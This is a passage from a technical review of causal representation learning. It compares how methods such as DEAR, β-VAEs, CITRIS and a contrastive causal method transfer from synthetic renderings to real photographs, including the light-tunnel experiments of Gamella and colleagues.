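*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the transfer test with a few labels. Its method, DEAR, trains an encoder and an image generator together. DEAR normally includes a causal model of the factors, but Shen and colleagues left it out because MPI3D's factors are independent. They assumed labels for about 100 images and compared DEAR with a β-TCVAE that also had labels.

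The table shows the paper's version of the FactorVAE score, which needs no majority vote because the labels tie each factor to a particular number in the code. Guessing would score at most about 0.14.

| Trained on | Tested on | DEAR | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.49 | 0.36 |
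| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.56 | 0.34 |

When trained on photographs, DEAR did as well on them as it did on renderings, so camera images are not inherently too hard. But encoders trained on either set failed on the other, even though people can hardly tell the two apart. This suggests that encoders become tied to small details of their training images. DEAR's lead over the β-TCVAE shrank from 0.37 on renderings to 0.13 on photographs, so a comparison made only on renderings would exaggerate its advantage on photographs. These are single values without a spread across seeds.

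*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer with a robot finger that pushes a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. The factors are the finger's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and hue. About half of the 2.9 billion combinations are impossible because the finger would have to pass through the cube or the floor, so the factors are not fully independent. The researchers rendered one million of the possible scenes and took 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

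In one study, researchers trained 1,080 β-VAEs on rendered images, half of the models on pairs of images that differ in one factor. Of the models trained on pairs, 29 per cent had a DCI disentanglement score above 0.99. The researchers then trained predictors to infer the factors from the models' codes for rendered images, and tested the predictors on other images.

Disentanglement helped as long as the encoder had been trained on similar images. For example, predictors trained only on red cubes made smaller errors on cubes of other colours if the code was disentangled. For photographs, which the encoder had not been trained on, disentanglement was at best weakly linked to accuracy. A nearly perfect score on renderings is therefore weak evidence that the same encoder will work well on photographs.

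Adding noise to the training images made a much bigger difference. Dittadi and colleagues combined fine noise in individual pixels with soft grey blotches, which they designed by eye to resemble the uneven light in the photographs. The predictors then located the cube in photographs with an average error below 5 per cent of its range on each axis, or about a centimetre. This is the most encouraging transfer result of the group, but it depended on seeing the real images first. It also shows only that a predictor can recover the cube's position from the code, not that the code keeps position separate from the other factors.

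The distinction matters in a newer study with less closely matched images. In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) trained autoencoders on pairs of synthetic images and applied them to ordinary photographs. One set of photographs, Coil, shows 100 objects on a turntable, with rotations and scale changes added afterwards. The other, RGB-D Objects, shows household objects against cluttered backgrounds. Classifiers predicted each factor from either the whole code or only the number that best represented that factor. The table gives average results before any further training on the photographs.

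| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, whole code | Accuracy, best number | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Coloured dSprites | 68% | 58% | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Coloured dSprites | Coil | 25% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Coloured dSprites | RGB-D Objects | 50% | 29% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Coil | RGB-D Objects | 48% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The targets have different factors, so accuracies are comparable only within a row or between the last two rows. A code trained on flat coloured shapes predicted the category of a household object with 86 per cent accuracy, but the best single number in the code reached only 37 per cent, so the useful information was spread over several numbers. The 86 per cent may overstate how well the encoder captured category, because there was only one object per category and its background could have identified it. For the object's pose, which had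 263 possible values, accuracy was no better than guessing.

Training on photographs of other objects did not help, as the last row shows. How much the two image sets differ seems to matter more than whether the source images were rendered or photographed. Dapueto and colleagues conclude that transfer requires some similarity between the sets, including similar ranges for related factors. Unsupervised fine-tuning on the target usually improved accuracy, but it sometimes lowered disentanglement, for example from 0.078 to 0.055 on RGB-D Objects, although they say it never does harm. They tested only variational autoencoders, so newer methods based on diffusion or flow matching might transfer differently.

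### A light tunnel with five known inputs

An encoder that fails to transfer might still have worked if it had been trained on photographs. Gamella and colleagues therefore trained causal methods on data from a physical apparatus, a light tunnel. The tunnel is a long chamber with a light source at one end. The source has red, green and blue lamps with separate brightness settings, and its light passes through two linear polarisers in rotating frames before it reaches a camera. The factors to recover are the three brightness levels and the two polariser angles. Other sensors measure the light at three positions, the lamps' current and the polariser angles.

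The physics is simple. Up to the point where the camera overexposes, pixel values rise almost linearly with the brightness of the lamps. By Malus' law, the polarisers scale the light by

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. Angles of 20 and 50 degrees therefore dim the light exactly as much as angles of 60 and 90 degrees. Polarisers 45 degrees apart halve the light, as halving the brightness of all three lamps would. To recover both angles, an encoder has to use fainter clues, such as the slight change of colour when the polarisers are nearly crossed, and probably the reflections on their frames.

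The photographs do contain these clues. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled photographs predicted the inputs for 500 others with an R² of 0.976. If this is a plain average over the five inputs, each input had an R² of at least 0.88. The same check on the separate photographs for CITRIS gave 0.914, which leaves more room for one poorly visible input. Gamella and colleagues present the check only as evidence that the factors are visible, because a supervised network has a much easier task than the methods being tested.

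The photographs also contain two kinds of noise that renderings lack. One comes from the light source, which controls its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, and this flicker interacts with the camera in complicated ways. The other comes from the camera itself. The polariser angles change the relative strength of the two, so a model that adds the same random noise to every image would be wrong.

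To find out how much such details matter, the researchers built a simulated copy of the tunnel. Its sensor readings come from equations based on physics and the sensors' data sheets, and its images come from a small neural network trained on 108,900 photographs. The same inputs always give the same output, so the copy lacks the real tunnel's noise. It also smooths out some of the fine reflections on the polariser frames.

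### What the three methods recovered

The contrastive causal method, by Buchholz and colleagues (2023), learns from photographs taken with and without interventions. It assumes linear causal links between the factors and one intervention on each factor, and returns the factors and a causal graph. The method called Contrastive Learning in the CausalVerse comparison is a different one. The multiview method tries to recover the factors that two kinds of measurement share. CITRIS learns from a sequence of photographs and a record of which factor someone changed at each step.

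The table gives results for the contrastive method and CITRIS, averaged over five runs. SHD is the structural Hamming distance between the learned and true graphs. For CITRIS, "right part" is the average R² for predicting each factor from the part of the code assigned to it, and "wrong part" is the highest R² for predicting a factor from a part assigned to something else.

| Measure | Ideal | Simulated copy | Real tunnel |
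|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method, MCC | 1 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| Contrastive method, SHD | 0 | 2.0 ± 0.0 | 7.6 ± 0.9 |
| CITRIS, right part | 1 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| CITRIS, wrong part | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.11 | 0.62 ± 0.09 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the copy, with an SHD of 2. The learned graph had as many arrows as the true one, so this means one arrow was in the wrong place. On the real tunnel, nearly four arrows were wrong on average, and the five runs produced very different graphs.

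The MCC of 0.89 on the copy is an average, so the method may not have recovered every factor well. Perfect recovery of the three brightness levels and a correlation of only 0.73 for each polariser angle would give the same score. The dependence between the factors may also have inflated the score.

The multiview method uses the photographs, which depend on all five factors, and the light and current readings, which depend only on the three brightness levels. A code shared by these two views should therefore contain the brightness levels but not the angles. A code shared by the photographs and the first angle sensor should contain θ₁ but not θ₂, and the reverse should hold for the second sensor.

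The method always predicted the shared factors better than the others, but the difference was barely noticeable for the polariser angles. This is surprising because each angle sensor gives an almost exact linear reading of its polariser, so an encoder for that view needs to do little more than pass on one number. The results on the copy were similar.

Two details of the scoring make this failure harder to interpret. The factors are dependent, so some of the overlap may be harmless, and only a baseline computed from the true factor values would show how much. Gamella and colleagues also average R² over the two encoders in each pair, which hides how much of the failure came from the image encoder. They suspect that the image encoder never learned the faint traces of the angles, whereas the lamps' colours are easy to learn because the camera already records red, green and blue separately.

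CITRIS had the clearest failure. Its test photographs had independently drawn factors, so dependence between them cannot explain the R² of about 0.6 for predicting a factor from the wrong part of the code. The network had learned something about the factors but had not assigned it to the right parts of the code. Interventions were not scarce either. The researchers changed one randomly chosen factor with probability 0.7 at each step, or about 11,200 interventions per factor in the 80,000 training photographs.

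### Noise or fragile code

Noise is a plausible explanation for why the contrastive method, alone of the three, worked much better on the copy. The method's guarantee and published code both assume that the same factors always produce the same image. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard for the method to detect interventions. The interventions were large, each shifting its factor by at least seven standard deviations of the noise in the causal model. If the method could not detect them, the difficulty must be in recovering the factors from the images.

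But the copy also lacks reflections and other fine detail, which could explain the difference instead of noise. Averaging many real photographs taken at the same settings would help distinguish these explanations. The average of 100 photographs with independent noise has a tenth of the noise but keeps every fixed reflection. If the contrastive method worked on such averages, noise would be the likely cause of its failure.

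Noise cannot be the main reason the multiview method and CITRIS failed, because removing it hardly helped. The theory behind CITRIS also explicitly allows for noise. Gamella and colleagues attribute these failures to the methods' heavy dependence on implementation choices, such as the network's architecture and how the images are prepared. Even the contrastive method failed in early experiments when the noise in the causal model did not have a mean of zero.

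To rule out their own mistakes, they used the original code wherever possible, got help from its developers, and first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper. For CITRIS, they also tried training for twice as long, using a different model of how the factors change over time, and fixing in advance which code numbers belonged to which factor. None of these changes improved the final score. They suspect that a failure in one of the method's many components may spread to the rest, but could not find the exact cause. They suggest a simpler test with only the three lamps as factors, which would show whether the polarisers are the problem.

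"Fragile code" is therefore a reasonable description, but it does not fully explain the failure, because the experiment does not separate poor training from an objective that suits this scene badly. The experiment does show that published results on more complicated-looking renderings did not guarantee success on a much simpler image.

### How much weight the failures can bear

Gamella and colleagues caution that the failures don't show how well structural causal models describe natural systems, because the factor values still came from an invented causal graph. In the CITRIS test, for example, the second polariser turned towards the first when the blue lamp was brighter than the red one and away from it otherwise, though no law of optics requires this.

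They also argue that only a failure is truly informative, because a method that fails in a controlled box will probably fail in messier places, while one that succeeds there may still fail elsewhere. The claim about failure is the less safe of the two. The light tunnel is physically simple, but its two angles leave unusually faint traces, and a scene with large moving objects might be easier for an encoder despite its more complicated physics. A failure in the tunnel is a good reason to doubt a general claim that a method works on real images, but the method might still succeed on another apparatus.

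The study also tested only one method from each family, favouring methods whose code was public or available on request, and took most settings from the original papers. A different multiview method, or the same one with a better image encoder, might separate the angles. The results are strong evidence against assuming that these methods work without adjustment, but much weaker evidence against each family as a whole.

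### Why synthetic tests remain useful

Gamella and colleagues consider synthetic data crucial for developing and checking new methods, and do not want to replace it. In their own experiment, all three failures would have looked alike with photographs alone, and noise would have been an obvious explanation. The simulated copy showed that two of the methods had a problem even without noise.

They object when researchers test a new method only on their own synthetic data, which they call an inherent conflict of interest. Such data usually satisfy the method's assumptions. This is reasonable for checking a theorem, but a good result provides little evidence of how the method will perform on data that weren't designed for it. Researchers can also choose scenes that suit their method without meaning to mislead anyone.

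Shared benchmarks reduce this problem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent to test their own theory, but Gamella and colleagues now count it among the valuable tests that are not tailored to one method.

Even researchers who use someone else's data often choose simulated data. Li and colleagues chose CausalVerse because real-world datasets rarely come with the true causal factors. The tunnel's public data provide ground truth for five factors, and the original experiments took only about 100 hours on graphics processors, so computing time is not a strong reason to avoid testing on them.

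### What later work has done

Several works from 2026 use the tunnel for different tasks. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results at finding the causal graph among variables that the tunnel's sensors measured, which requires no image encoder. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses tunnel images, but trains linear probes on a fixed CLIP network to study how well predictions hold up when conditions change.

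*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset as the 2025 test to predict a light sensor's reading from the lamps' settings, with both polariser angles hidden. It uses the simulated tunnel to choose which experimental data to give the model, then keeps that choice for the real measurements. Gondal and colleagues similarly chose settings on renderings. Success on any of these tasks would not count as passing the original test, in which a method must recover the five inputs from unlabelled images.

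Researchers also disagree about what is holding the field back. Gamella and colleagues consider the theory quite advanced and call for more work on reliable code. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) think the assumptions behind the methods are more to blame. Each assumption may be reasonable in some setting, but real systems rarely satisfy all of them at once. For example, a robot's successive video frames are not independent, and one command may change several factors together. The tunnel results partly support both views, since the contrastive method failed when the images broke one of its assumptions, while the other two methods failed even on the copy.

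Acartürk and colleagues respond with a weaker goal, which is to recover the whole block of factors that interventions affect rather than every factor separately. Their proof allows interventions that change several unknown factors at once, provided that the block contains all the direct causes of its members and that the interventions together are varied enough. In an experiment that broke further assumptions, the learned code still kept much of the information about the block of factors describing a robot's pose. The robot was simulated, so the method has yet to be tested on images from a real camera.
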